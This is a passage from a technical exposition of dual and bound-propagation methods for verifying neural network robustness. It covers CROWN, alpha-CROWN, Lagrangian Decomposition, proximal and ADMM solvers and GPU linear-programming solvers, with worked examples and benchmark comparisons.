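In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4 on [−1, 1], let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two neurons. The dual function is

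1/4 − |μ₁ + μ₂| + min(−μ₁, 0, μ₁ − λ₁) + min(−μ₂, 0, μ₂ − λ₂) + min(0, λ₁ + 1) + min(0, λ₂ − 1).

If all multipliers are zero, the value is −3/4. Interval arithmetic, which uses only the fact that both neurons' outputs lie between 0 and 1, also gives this value. The maximum is −1/4, at μ = (−1/2, 1/2) and λ = (−1, 1).

The method also works with activations other than ReLUs and input sets other than boxes. For a sigmoid σ, the minimum over z lies at l, at u, or where μ = λσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is a quadratic equation in σ(z). The method uses the input set only to minimize a linear function over it, so the set need not be convex. For example, if an attacker may change at most ten pixels, the verifier calculates how far each pixel could lower the linear function and adds up the ten largest reductions.

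The dual for ReLU networks only reproduces the triangle relaxation's bound, so Dvijotham and colleagues concentrated their experiments on sigmoid and tanh networks. They allowed 300 seconds for each image and wrong class. For perturbations of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels, the proven upper limit on the error rate nearly matched the error rate found by an attack.

### Multipliers and passes per step

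The 2018 dual has two multipliers per hidden neuron. De Palma and colleagues test a CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 ReLUs. The dual for this network therefore has 12,488 multipliers.

The solver computes the values of c by applying the transposed weights to each layer's multipliers, as backpropagation does with gradients. The supergradient for μ_k is z_k − W_k y_{k−1} − b_k at the inner solution, and computing it takes the same multiplications as a forward pass. For both computations, the solver can use the fast convolution routines in machine-learning libraries, whereas a general-purpose linear programming solver usually treats a convolution as a large matrix with many repeated entries. A graphics processor can also work on several hundred of these dual problems at once.

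The solver can process all layers simultaneously because their multipliers are already known, whereas in an ordinary pass each layer needs the result of the layer before it. However, a change in one layer's multipliers affects only the neighbouring layers at the next step, so it takes about m steps to reach a layer m places away. It therefore helps to start from multipliers that are already consistent across the whole network.

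Computing intermediate bounds through the dual adds many more problems to solve. For a box of inputs, interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges in the first layer, but each of the 2,148 neurons in the later layers of the CIFAR-10 network needs a lower and an upper bound, which requires solving 4,296 dual problems. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest running the same ascent on such problems, but De Palma and colleagues consider this too slow and use bound propagation instead.

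### Bound propagation as one point of the dual

If λ = c for every neuron, the minimisations over y contribute nothing, and only μ is left to choose. Bound propagation chooses it in one backward pass. The pass starts from λ_{n−1} = −W_nᵀ. At each unstable neuron it sets

μ = aλ if λ < 0,  μ = λu/(u − l) if λ > 0,

and it then computes λ_{k−1} = W_kᵀμ_k for the layer before. For stable neurons, μ equals λ if the ReLU passes its input through and 0 if it outputs zero.

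These formulas substitute linear bounds for the neuron's output y, which has coefficient −λ in the current lower bound on f. If this coefficient is positive, the verifier replaces y with a lower bound az, and if it is negative, with the upper edge of the triangle. The dual terms equal the constants that this substitution adds. For λ < 0, the smallest of μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u is 0, and the line az has no constant term. For λ > 0, both μl and (μ − λ)u equal λul/(u − l), which is the constant term of the upper edge multiplied by −λ. De Palma and colleagues prove that every bound-propagation method for ReLU networks corresponds to a dual point in this way.

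The slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's 2018 method uses a = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper edge. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use the same slope, as Salman and colleagues point out. CROWN and DeepPoly don't require the lines to be parallel. CROWN uses a = 1 if u ≥ −l and a = 0 otherwise.

For the running example, a slope of a gives the bound −1/4 − |a − 1/2|. Wong and Kolter's slope is 1/2, which gives −1/4, the best possible value. CROWN's slope is 1, which gives −3/4, no better than interval arithmetic. On trained networks, however, CROWN is usually tighter than Wong and Kolter's method.

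A likely explanation is the area between the line az and the ReLU over the range [l, u], which is

al²/2 + (1 − a)u²/2.

CROWN's rule minimizes this area to the smaller of l²/2 and u²/2. Wong and Kolter's slope gives |l|u/2. For a range of [−1, 0.2], the areas are 0.02 and 0.1. If the output is just this one ReLU, CROWN's slope of 0 gives the exact lower bound of 0, while Wong and Kolter's slope of 1/6 gives −1/6.

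However, the area is calculated for each neuron separately, while the best slope in the running example depends on how two neurons interact. For a range of [−1, 1], the area is 1/2 whatever the slope, so it can't be used to choose between slopes. The slope 1/2 is best only because it matches the slope of the second neuron's upper bound, which makes the two terms in x cancel. Neither rule is always better, and De Palma and colleagues compute intermediate bounds with both and keep the tighter result for each layer.

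### Lagrangian Decomposition

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, halve the number of multipliers. They group the constraints of the triangle relaxation. One group contains the input set and the first linear layer, and each of the others contains the triangles of one hidden layer and the linear layer after it.

The vector z_k then belongs to two groups, as the result of one group's linear layer and as the ReLU input in the next group. Each group receives its own copy. Write z_k^A for the result and z_k^B for the ReLU input. The copies have to be equal, and only this constraint has multipliers, ρ_k:

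q(ρ) = min of f + Σ ρ_k·(z_k^B − z_k^A).

For the CIFAR-10 network, this leaves 6,244 multipliers, one per hidden neuron.

Within a group, an unstable neuron contributes the minimum of ρz − cy over its triangle, where c now comes from the next layer's ρ. The minimum lies at one of the triangle's three corners and equals

min(ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u).

The supergradient for ρ_k is z_k^B − z_k^A, the difference between the two copies. If the two copies are equal for every k, the inner solution satisfies every constraint of the triangle relaxation and the bound is at its maximum.

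In the running example, ascent starts from ρ = (−3/4, 1/4), where the bound is −1. The inner solution has x = −1, so the first group gives both neurons the input −1. In the second group, the solution is at the corner (0, 0) for the first neuron and (1, 1) for the second, so its copies of the inputs are 0 and 1. The disagreement is (1, 2), and a step of size 1/8 moves ρ to (−5/8, 1/2), which raises the bound to −3/8.

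At this point the corners (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally good for the second neuron. If the solver picks (−1, 0), the disagreement is (1, 0), and another step of the same size reaches the maximum, −1/4. If it picks (1, 1), the disagreement is again (1, 2), and the step lowers the bound to −3/4. Both disagreements are valid supergradients, so a step along a valid supergradient can make the bound worse.

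Bunel and colleagues prove that q(μ) is at least as large as the 2018 dual value for the same μ and any λ. The reason is visible in a single unstable neuron:

min(μl, 0, (μ − c)u) ≥ min(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u) + min(0, (λ − c)u).

The left side minimises μz − cy with z and y jointly constrained by the triangle. The right side splits the same expression into μz − λy and (λ − c)y and minimises each part separately, which can lower the result but never raise it. For μ = (−1/2, 1/2) in the running example, q is −1/4, while the 2018 dual with λ = 0 gives −7/4.

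De Palma and colleagues add in their later version of the theorem that the two sides are equal when λ = c. So q(μ) is the 2018 dual maximised over λ, and the decomposition replaces that half of the search with a formula. Both duals have the same maximum, the optimum of the triangle relaxation, so the decomposition's only possible advantage is reaching it faster.

### Optimising the slopes: α-CROWN

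A verifier can also run gradient ascent on the slopes of bound propagation. Xu and colleagues introduced this method, now known as α-CROWN. Each iteration computes a bound in one backward pass, uses automatic differentiation to get the bound's gradient with respect to the slopes, takes a step, and clips the slopes to [0, 1] so that the bound stays valid. If the method starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps the best bound it finds, that bound is at least as tight as CROWN's.

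Only unstable neurons need slopes. A single backward pass carries the effect of a changed slope through all earlier layers, while gradient ascent on ρ or μ spreads a change by one layer per step.

With fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the optimum of the triangle relaxation, provided that the ranges l ≤ z ≤ u follow from its other constraints. The lower edge of the triangle, max(0, z), is the largest of the lines az with a between 0 and 1. By the minimax theorem, choosing the slopes before minimising over the network variables gives the same optimal value as choosing them afterwards. If the ranges come from a tighter method and exclude points that the other constraints allow, a dual that keeps the ranges in its inner problem can give a higher bound.

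Finding the best slopes may be difficult, because the bound need not be concave in them. With one hidden layer and fixed intermediate bounds, the multipliers are linear in the slopes and the bound is concave. With more layers, the backward pass multiplies the slopes of different layers together. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1/2) − x/4 for x in [−1, 1],

where the last term can pass through stable neurons. Let a₁ be the slope for the inner ReLU and a₂ the slope for the outer one. The bound is the minimum over x of a₂(a₁x − 1/2) − x/4, which is

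−|a₁a₂ − 1/4| − a₂/2.

The bound reaches its maximum of −1/8, which is also the true minimum of f, at a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1/4. But at a₁ = a₂ = 0 the bound is −1/4, and no small change of the slopes improves it, so an ascent that starts at this point makes no progress. An ascent with small steps reaches the maximum if it starts from CROWN's slopes, a₁ = a₂ = 1.

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues objected that the backpropagation-like form of Wong and Kolter's formulation makes the optimisation non-convex. The dual function itself is concave in μ and λ, so every local maximum is global, though gradient ascent on the multipliers may be slow.

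### Improving the intermediate bounds as well

The intermediate bounds that define the triangles also come from bound propagation, so they depend on slopes. α-CROWN can differentiate through this calculation and improve the intermediate bounds together with the final bound. The resulting bound can be tighter than the exact solution of the linear program with the original intermediate bounds.

To see how, let the running example feed another ReLU:

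z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4,  f = 4/5 − ReLU(z).

CROWN's slope of 1 gives z the range [−3/4, 5/4]. The linear program allows z to reach 3/4, where the upper edge of the triangle for this range is at 15/16. The best bound on f is therefore 4/5 − 15/16 = −0.1375, even if the solver finds the exact optimum. With slopes of 1/2 in the first layer, the range of z shrinks to [−1/4, 3/4]. The upper edge is then at 3/4 when z is 3/4, and the bound on f is 0.05, which proves the property.

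This does not break the convex relaxation barrier. A verifier that also solved a linear program for each intermediate bound, as Salman and colleagues' exact method does, would find the same range, [−1/4, 3/4]. In general, optimised slopes cannot give tighter bounds than that method, but they avoid its huge number of linear programs.

Optimising every bound takes a lot of memory, because the best slopes for one neuron's lower bound may be poor for another neuron's bound. With separate slopes for each bound, the CIFAR-10 network with 6,244 ReLUs could need about 18 million slopes if every ReLU were unstable. Sharing slopes between bounds reduces this number but can make the bounds looser.

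### A comparison with equal time budgets

De Palma and colleagues compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10 test images, using the network with 6,244 ReLUs. They trained it on adversarial examples with changes of up to 8/255 and computed bounds for changes of up to 12/255. For each image they bounded the nine margins between the correct class and the others. All methods used the same intermediate bounds, and all the iterative dual solvers started from CROWN's multipliers.

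The experiment bounded each margin from above, which is the same calculation applied to −f. It therefore measures the tightness of the bounds and does not show how many images a method could verify. Tightness here is the distance to the exact optimum of the triangle relaxation, so it captures only the optimisation gap.

They chose each dual solver's number of iterations so that all the solvers took the same average time, and repeated this for three time budgets. The table orders the methods by average tightness.

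| Method, from loosest to tightest | How it chooses the multipliers |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | All zero |
| Wong and Kolter | One backward pass, parallel lines |
| CROWN | One backward pass, slopes of 0 or 1 |
| 2018 dual | Supergradient ascent on μ and λ |
| 2018 dual, converted | The same ascent, then one evaluation of q(μ) |
| Lagrangian Decomposition | Supergradient ascent on ρ |
| Lagrangian Decomposition, proximal solver | Ascent with an added quadratic term |
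| Gurobi, a commercial solver | Exact solution of the linear program |

Evaluating q(μ) at the end of an ascent on the 2018 dual is a direct test of the theorem. It tightens the bound, but running the whole ascent on q tightens it more. This advantage does not come from extra steps, because a step on q takes longer. In a related experiment, 260 steps on the 2018 dual took about as long as 160 on the decomposition. Both solvers used the same optimiser and the same step sizes, which were the best found for each, so the difference most likely comes from the dual itself.

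Bunel and colleagues found a wider gap between the two duals on a network with ordinary training. For some images, the 2018 dual still gave rather loose bounds after 1,040 steps.

Gurobi was by far the slowest, but it ran on four CPU cores while the other methods used a GPU. Stopping it early made its bounds much worse and saved hardly any time, because each iteration of its simplex algorithm takes a long time.

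The dual solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. Most of the difference comes from the number of passes. The solvers ran 1,040 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, for a total of about 2,000 passes, while CROWN needs one. Even the smallest budget removed the loosest of CROWN's bounds, and larger budgets improved the average considerably. De Palma and colleagues consider the extra time worthwhile because tighter bounds speed up branch-and-bound.

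The comparison does not include α-CROWN, so it does not show whether slopes or multipliers are the better variables for a given amount of time. Optimised slopes are well established in current tools, including α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, and SuperSimple, the minimal entry that never splits. De Palma and colleagues use Lagrangian Decomposition in their verifier, BaDNB. The success of α,β-CROWN is only weak evidence that optimised slopes are better than Lagrangian Decomposition, because the verifier also depends on its attacks, splitting rules and years of engineering.

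## Faster dual solvers and where they fail

Supergradient ascent uses only the slope of the dual at the current multipliers, so a step near a kink can overshoot the maximum. Several groups have tried to speed up the ascent by adding curvature to the problem each step solves, or by replacing the multipliers with other variables. With fixed intermediate bounds, the optimum, d*, is the same for all these methods, so they can reduce only the optimisation gap.

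### Proximal steps

A proximal step moves from multipliers ρ to the ρ′ that maximises the dual minus a penalty on the distance moved:

q(ρ′) − (η/2)‖ρ′ − ρ‖².

De Palma and colleagues apply this to the dual q of Lagrangian Decomposition. Since q is concave, the penalty makes each subproblem strongly concave with constant η. Each subproblem still has kinks but has a single maximiser, and the step stops at a kink instead of jumping over it.

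The running example's dual, g(a) = −1/4 − |a − 1/2|, shows the effect of η. Its slope is 1 to the left of 1/2, so a proximal step from there moves a right by 1/η, or to the maximum at 1/2 if that is nearer. Starting from a = 0, the method reaches the maximum in one step with η = 1 but needs five steps of length 1/10 with η = 10.

Exact proximal ascent on a piecewise linear dual reaches a maximiser in finitely many steps. If the dual is sharp with constant α, every supergradient away from the maximum has length at least α. The length of a proximal step is that of a supergradient at the new point, divided by η. Each step that does not reach a maximiser therefore reduces the squared distance to the nearest one by at least (α/η)², so an ascent starting at distance D needs at most (ηD/α)² + 1 steps. With a small enough η, one step suffices, but the penalty is then almost zero and the subproblem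 is as hard as the original problem.

To solve a subproblem, De Palma and colleagues swap the maximisation over the multipliers with the minimisation over the network variables. This leaves the problem of minimising the augmented Lagrangian,

f + Σ ρ_k·(z_k^B − z_k^A) + Σ (1/(2η_k))‖z_k^B − z_k^A‖²,

where z_k^A and z_k^B are the two copies of layer k's ReLU inputs and each layer can have its own η_k. The new multipliers are ρ_k + (z_k^B − z_k^A)/η_k.

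De Palma and colleagues say the quadratic term makes this problem strongly convex. It does make the subproblem in the multipliers strongly concave, which is equivalent up to sign, but the minimisation over the network variables is not strongly convex. There, the quadratic term depends only on the disagreement between the copies, so it does not change when both copies of a ReLU input rise by the same amount, and the rest of the objective is linear. A larger η increases the curvature in the multipliers and reduces it in the disagreement.

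### The Frank–Wolfe inner loop

The augmented Lagrangian has no closed-form minimum, because the quadratic term ties each layer to the next. De Palma and colleagues minimise it approximately with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces a smooth objective with a series of linear ones:

1. Replace the objective with its tangent plane at the current point and minimise that over the constraints. This is the inner problem of q again, at the multipliers ρ_k + (z_k^B − z_k^A)/η_k, so the solution for each unstable neuron is still one of the triangle's three corners.
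2. Move a fraction γ of the way towards this solution. Along the connecting line the objective is a parabola, so the best γ is minus its initial slope divided by its curvature, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Do this for one group of constraints at a time, so that each layer can use the values just computed for its neighbours.

The points satisfy the constraints because they are averages of points that do, so the solver never has to project them back onto the set formed by the triangles and the linear layer after them.

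In the running example with a = 0 and η = 1, the subproblem is to minimise −x/2 − 1/4 + x²/2 over [−1, 1]. The ordinary inner solution at a = 0 is x = 1. The slope there is 1/2, so the tangent is lowest at x = −1. Moving a fraction γ of the way towards −1 gives x = 1 − 2γ, so the objective as a function of γ has initial slope −1 and curvature 4. The best γ is therefore 1/4, which gives x = 1/2. The new multiplier is a = 0 + x/η = 1/2, which is the exact answer.

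The line always contains the minimum when there is only one variable, but with thousands of variables the loop needs many rounds to converge. De Palma and colleagues stop it after two. The bound stays valid because the solver finishes by evaluating q exactly at the multipliers it has reached.

The solver has more settings to tune than supergradient ascent. For the comparison with equal time budgets, De Palma and colleagues raised η linearly from 10 to 500 during the ascent. They also added momentum, which carries part of each multiplier update into the next, with a coefficient of 0.3. Inside branch-and-bound, where each subproblem starts from its parent's multipliers, they dropped the momentum and fixed η at 100.

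One hundred proximal steps take about as long as 160 supergradient steps on q. The next table shows how much of the proximal solver's lead in the equal-time comparison remained when the solvers were used in branch-and-bound, on 100 CIFAR-10 properties per network. Times are averages in seconds, counting each timeout as one hour.

| Network | ReLUs | 2018 dual | Decomposition, supergradient | Decomposition, proximal |
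|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 813 | 776 | 809 |
| Wide | 6,244 | 639 | 562 | 499 |
| Deep | 6,756 | 257 | 229 | 207 |

The proximal solver was about 4% slower than supergradient ascent on the smallest network and about 10% faster on the other two. Added curvature helps here, but far less than one might expect from the step counts for smooth and strongly convex functions. The inner loop uses up much of the time the better steps save.

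### Smoothing the dual

Another way to remove the kinks is to add a quadratic to the inner problem itself, a technique that Yurii Nesterov described in 2005. In the running example, adding (m/2)x² gives

g_m(a) = min over x in [−1, 1] of (a − 1/2)x − 1/4 + (m/2)x².

Without the box, the minimum would be at x = −(a − 1/2)/m. This point lies inside the box when |a − 1/2| ≤ m, and otherwise the solution is an endpoint. Hence

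g_m(a) = −1/4 − (a − 1/2)²/(2m)  if |a − 1/2| ≤ m,

g_m(a) = −1/4 − |a − 1/2| + m/2  otherwise.

A parabola replaces the kink in g_m. The slope of g_m changes at a rate of at most 1/m, so gradient ascent can use a fixed step size of m. As before, a strongly convex inner problem makes the dual smooth but not strongly concave, since g_m is still linear outside the parabola.

The smoothed value is not a safe lower bound. Because x² is at most 1, g_m can exceed g by up to m/2. With m = 0.1, g_m(0) is −0.70, while the true bound at a = 0 is −0.75. This error can produce a false proof. The minimum of f(x) = 0.99 − x on [−1, 1] is −0.01, but adding 0.05x² raises it to 0.04, so a verifier that used the smoothed value as a bound would wrongly report that f is always positive.

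The verifier can correct this by subtracting m/2 from g_m(a), or by evaluating the original g once at the final multipliers a. The second method takes one more pass but never gives a worse bound, since g(a) ≥ g_m(a) − m/2.

In this example, proximal steps add the same quadratic as smoothing, with m = 1/η, because the supergradient with respect to a is x. In general, though, the augmented Lagrangian penalises disagreement between copies, which is zero at every point that satisfies the relaxation, so its exact minimum never exceeds d*. Smoothing also penalises points that satisfy every constraint, such as x = 1 in the false proof, so its minimum can exceed the true minimum of f.

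A smaller m reduces the smoothing error but increases the number of steps. For a total error of 0.01, half of which can come from smoothing, m can be 0.01. If the starting distance is 1, the guarantee for accelerated methods is then 200 steps, compared with 10,000 for a function with kinks. But with N variables between −1 and 1, each with its own quadratic, the smoothing error can reach Nm/2. For 10,000 variables, m has to fall to 10⁻⁶. If each variable also has its own multiplier, as in the example, the guarantee grows to 20,000 steps with smoothing and 100 million without it. Smoothing still gives the better guarantee, but it does not make the dual of a large network quick to solve.

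### Operator splitting

*DeepSplit* (2021) keeps the quadratic penalty on disagreement but replaces Frank–Wolfe with the alternating direction method of multipliers, known as ADMM. This method divides the variables into two blocks, arranged so that no two layers interact while one block stays fixed. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Minimise the augmented Lagrangian over the first block with the second fixed.
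2. Minimise it over the second block with the first fixed.
3. Change the multipliers in proportion to the disagreement that remains.

The small problems in the first two steps have closed-form solutions. For a ReLU, the solver needs the point of the triangle nearest to a given point, which lies in the interior, on an edge or at a corner. For a linear layer, it needs the pair (y, Wy + b) nearest to a given pair (p, r). Setting the gradient of the squared distance to zero gives

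y = (I + WᵀW)⁻¹(p + Wᵀ(r − b)).

The matrix I + WᵀW is the same for every iteration and image, so the solver can factorise it once and reuse the result.

The penalty also makes the dual differentiable, because all inner solutions now have the same disagreement, which leaves only one supergradient.

ADMM, however, loses the "anytime" property. It minimises over one block at a time rather than jointly, so it does not evaluate the dual function exactly. Before it converges, the copies of a variable differ, and the objective there can lie above or below the relaxed minimum. To get a valid bound after stopping early, a verifier has to evaluate an ordinary dual function at the current multipliers, and that value can be minus infinity if some variables are unbounded in the inner problem.

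*DeepSplit* solved the convex relaxation about seven times as fast as Gurobi and ran on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier far larger than the networks De Palma and colleagues tested. It did worse than α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-10 images but better on reachability, which means bounding the states that a system controlled by a neural network can reach.

### Descending inside the relaxation

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, avoid multipliers as search variables altogether. They give each unstable neuron a number θ between 0 and 1 that fixes its height between the lower and upper edges of its triangle:

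y = (1 − θ)·max(0, z) + θ·u(z − l)/(u − l).

Once the input x and all the θ are fixed, one forward pass computes every other variable. The only constraints left are the input box and the ranges of θ, and the solver can project onto those by clipping each number. It can therefore use ordinary gradient descent, with backpropagation for the gradients.

Every choice of x and θ gives a point that satisfies the relaxation, so the objective value at that point is an upper bound on d*. If every θ is 0, the forward pass computes the real network's output, and descent on x is an ordinary adversarial attack.

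The new problem has the same minimum as the relaxation but is not convex, because the forward pass multiplies the θ of one layer by those of the next. Even one hidden layer can cause trouble. In the running example, the two edges of each triangle are (1 − |x|)/2 apart, so the objective is

1/4 + (θ₁ − θ₂)(1 − |x|)/2.

From x = 0 and θ₁ = θ₂ = 1/2, one gradient step of size 1 leads to θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, where the value is −1/4, the relaxed minimum. But at x = 1, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the value is 1/4 and no nearby point has a lower value, so descent stops at this spurious local minimum.

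Such minima occur only when a neuron is degenerate, meaning that its two edges meet, as they do at x = 1. Changing θ for that neuron does not move the current point but changes the slopes around it. The escape step therefore works backwards from the output, setting each degenerate neuron's θ to 0 if the objective increases with the neuron's output and to 1 if it decreases. In the example, this gives θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. The value is still 1/4, but moving x towards 0 now lowers it.

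Bunel, Hinder and colleagues prove that descent reaches an error of ε in O(1/ε) steps if it stays away from degenerate points. With a more elaborate escape procedure, they prove that it converges from any start in O(1/ε³) steps. The constants in these bounds can be very large. For example, if each of n stages doubles its input, the gradient can change at a rate of 4ⁿ, which is about a million for n = 10.

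### From a descent point to a certificate

An upper bound on d* proves nothing about the network, so the method also needs a dual value. Backpropagation already computes the derivative of the objective with respect to each neuron's output, and Bunel, Hinder and colleagues use these derivatives as multipliers. They replace the Lagrangian with its tangent plane at the current point and minimise that plane over simple ranges for all the variables. Because the Lagrangian is convex in the network variables, the result is a valid lower bound. The difference between the two values, the duality gap, is the furthest the solver could still be from d*.

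The convergence proofs assume that the edges are smooth, but the lower edge of a ReLU's triangle has a kink at x = 0. In the running example, the relaxed minimum lies exactly at this kink. The tangent there needs a slope s for max(0, x), and the certificate is −1/4 − |s − 1/2|, which is the dual function g with s in place of a. Machine-learning libraries usually set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, which gives a certificate of −3/4 even though the descent has found the exact minimum.

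On trained networks the certificates were much closer than this. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 architectures with 100, 8,308 and 46,912 hidden units, each with ReLUs and with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. They compared their method with an implementation of the 2018 Lagrangian relaxation. Their method stopped at a relative duality gap of 1% or after 50 iterations. The 2018 method stopped when its bound was tighter than theirs or after 500 iterations. The table shows average bounds in minimisation form, so higher values are tighter.

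| Network | Iterations, 2018 dual | Iterations, new method | Time (ms), 2018 dual | Time (ms), new method | Bound, 2018 dual | Bound, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, ReLU | 384 | 18 | 349 | 91 | −13.7 | −5.68 |
| Small, ReLU | 500 | 9 | 711 | 177 | −544 | −435 |
| Medium, ReLU | 284 | 5 | 1,100 | 175 | −1.6 million | −1.5 million |
| Tiny, softplus | 467 | 4 | 414 | 8 | −13.7 | −5.97 |
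| Small, softplus | 500 | 7 | 855 | 65 | −5,100 | −3,930 |
| Medium, softplus | 500 | 25 | 1,700 | 214 | −1.5 billion | −1.3 billion |

On the tiny ReLU network, a general-purpose convex solver found the exact optimum of −5.64 in 43 seconds, and the new method came within 0.04 of it in under a tenth of a second. During descent on the medium softplus network, no neuron came close enough to a corner to be degenerate, so the new method did not need the escape step. It reached the 1% gap on 73% to 100% of the problems for each ReLU network, but on only 59% for the medium softplus network.

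On the medium ReLU network, the new method takes 5 iterations and the old one 284, a ratio of 57, but the new method is only about 6 times faster in running time. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues write that an iteration takes roughly as long in both methods. However, the averages in the table suggest about 35 milliseconds per iteration for the new method and 4 for the old one. The new method's line search, which may try several step sizes per iteration, could account for part of the difference.

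A bigger problem is that the bounds average −1.5 million, which is useless for proving that a margin is positive. Even a 1% error in such a bound is 15,000. The experiment shows that five iterations can solve a very loose relaxation to low relative accuracy, but not how many the method would need when the bound is close to zero, the kind of property on which a verifier spends its time.

It also doesn't establish why the 2018 dual was slow. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues suspect that its kinks are the cause, but they also note that good starting values for its unbounded multipliers are hard to estimate. Bound propagation can supply such values, as it did in De Palma and colleagues' comparison. The new method is easier to start, with every variable at 0.5, and this may explain some of its lead.

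### Primal-dual methods

With restarts, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) converges at a linear rate on any linear program that has a solution. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues give a small problem on which it must nevertheless start slowly:

minimise −x_n, subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₋₁ for each later i.

The solution sets every variable to 1. The objective involves only x_n, and each constraint links only neighbouring variables. Starting from zero, PDHG passes the pressure to increase back along the chain link by link, so x₁ does not move for at least n − 1 iterations. The interpolation method needs only one. At the zero point, every θ is 1 and each variable copies the one before it. Backpropagation carries the gradient along the whole chain to x₁, and a long enough step moves all the variables to 1 together. (The start matters here too. If every θ is 0, the later variables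 all equal −1, and for chains of three or more variables the gradient is zero.)

They also tried an internal implementation of PDHG, but left it out of their tables because it had not converged after 100,000 iterations on the verification problems they tested.

The chain argument cannot explain that failure by itself. The medium network has seven layers, so information can pass from one end to the other in a handful of iterations rather than thousands. Poor conditioning of the constraints is a more likely cause, since the linear rate depends on a constant that can be extremely small. The experiment also dates from 2020, a year before Applegate and colleagues published their restart scheme. Verification also doesn't require convergence, because the multipliers may give a positive bound long before the iterates converge.

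### Linear-programming solvers on graphics processors

PDHG has improved a great deal since then. PDLP, a solver built on it, adds restarts, rescaling of the constraints and automatic step sizes, and cuPDLP runs the same approach on graphics processors (GPUs). Lu and Tang (2026) report in *H-PDLP* that versions with GPU support are now available in Gurobi, HiGHS, COPT, FICO Xpress and NVIDIA's cuOpt. GPUs suit PDHG, which relies mainly on multiplying by a sparse matrix. Lu and Yang measured the basic operations of linear-programming solvers on 383 problems and found that the GPU's advantage in this operation grows with the size of the problem. The advantage was smaller and less predictable for the matrix factorisations that interior-point methods rely on.

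This weakens some older comparisons. De Palma and colleagues ran Gurobi on a CPU, so their result does not show how a current GPU solver would perform on the same relaxations.

No published test appears to answer this. *cuPDLPx* (2025), a faster successor to cuPDLP, reports results on 383 relaxations from MIPLIB, a library of integer programs, and on 49 general benchmark problems. Lu and Tang also use general collections. The closest work is *B³-PWL* (2026), which uses cuPDLPx to compute bounds for many branch-and-bound subproblems at once. It writes each point on the graph of a piecewise linear function as a weighted average of breakpoints, where only two neighbouring weights can be nonzero. For an unstable ReLU, the breakpoints are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and dropping the condition on neighbours leaves exactly the triangle relaxation. The method could therefore be used for ReLU verification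 in principle, though specialised verifiers would be hard to beat.

Verification has one feature that should help these solvers, which is that every variable has a finite range. Write the relaxation as minimising c·x subject to bounds on Ax and a range ℓⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for each variable. For any multipliers λ with the right signs, let r = c − Aᵀλ. The dual value is then

Σ min(rⱼℓⱼ, rⱼuⱼ) + a term that depends only on λ and the bounds on Ax.

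This is finite for every permitted λ, so one multiplication by Aᵀ turns a rough solution into a valid bound. As Prasad and Sharma (2026) point out in *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming*, PDLP is known to struggle to reach high accuracy. A verifier with a comfortable margin does not need high accuracy.

Besides being unable to use fast convolution routines, a general solver can struggle with infeasible subproblems, which arise when splits contradict each other. On these subproblems the iterates of PDHG diverge. In theory a solver can recover a proof of infeasibility from the way they diverge, but Lu and Tang report that existing GPU solvers still have difficulty doing this reliably. Their own solver, H-PDLP, works on an enlarged problem that always has a solution, from which it can recover either an optimum or a proof that none exists. Because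 earlier studies had concentrated on problems with finite optima, they assembled 229 infeasible and 105 unbounded linear programs to test it.

Tuning may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Prasad and Sharma show that two of PDLP's parameters, one that rescales the constraints and one that balances steps in the variables against steps in the multipliers, can greatly change the convergence rate. The best values differ between families of problems, yet the open-source versions hard-code both. The relaxations of a single network share its weights and differ mainly in their bounds, so a verifier could tune these parameters on a few images and reuse the values for thousands of subproblems.

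## Tighter relaxations and what they cost

Raising d*, the best bound a relaxation allows, requires a tighter relaxation that excludes more of the points the network can never produce. Each new inequality adds a multiplier to the dual, so the dual problem usually gets larger as the relaxation gap shrinks. Some methods keep the dual small but must solve a harder inner problem.

Two small networks are useful for comparing these methods. One is the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4, where the triangle relaxation gives −1/4 and the true minimum is 1/4. The other has two inputs, each in [−1, 1]:

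h(x) = 5/2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its ReLUs output y₁ and y₂, whose sum never exceeds 2, so the minimum of h is 1/2. The upper edges of the two triangles add up to x₁ + 2, which can reach 3, so the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of only −1/2.

### Exponentially many inequalities per neuron

The triangle relates a ReLU's output y to the single number z = w·x + b and ignores the inputs that make up z. At x = (1, −1), for example, the first ReLU of h receives 0 and outputs 0, but its triangle permits any output up to 1. In 2020, Ross Anderson and colleagues described the convex hull of y together with the whole vector x. Their description has an extra variable p between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the ReLU passes its input through and 0 when it outputs zero. It also has one inequality for every subset I of the neuron's inputs:

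y ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − p)) + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢUᵢp + bp.

Here Lᵢ is the end of xᵢ's range where wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and Uᵢ is the end where it is largest. If p = 0, the right side is a sum of non-negative terms, and y is 0. If p = 1, the right side is at least w·x + b, which equals y. The empty and full subsets together give the upper edge of the triangle, and the other subsets tighten the relaxation.

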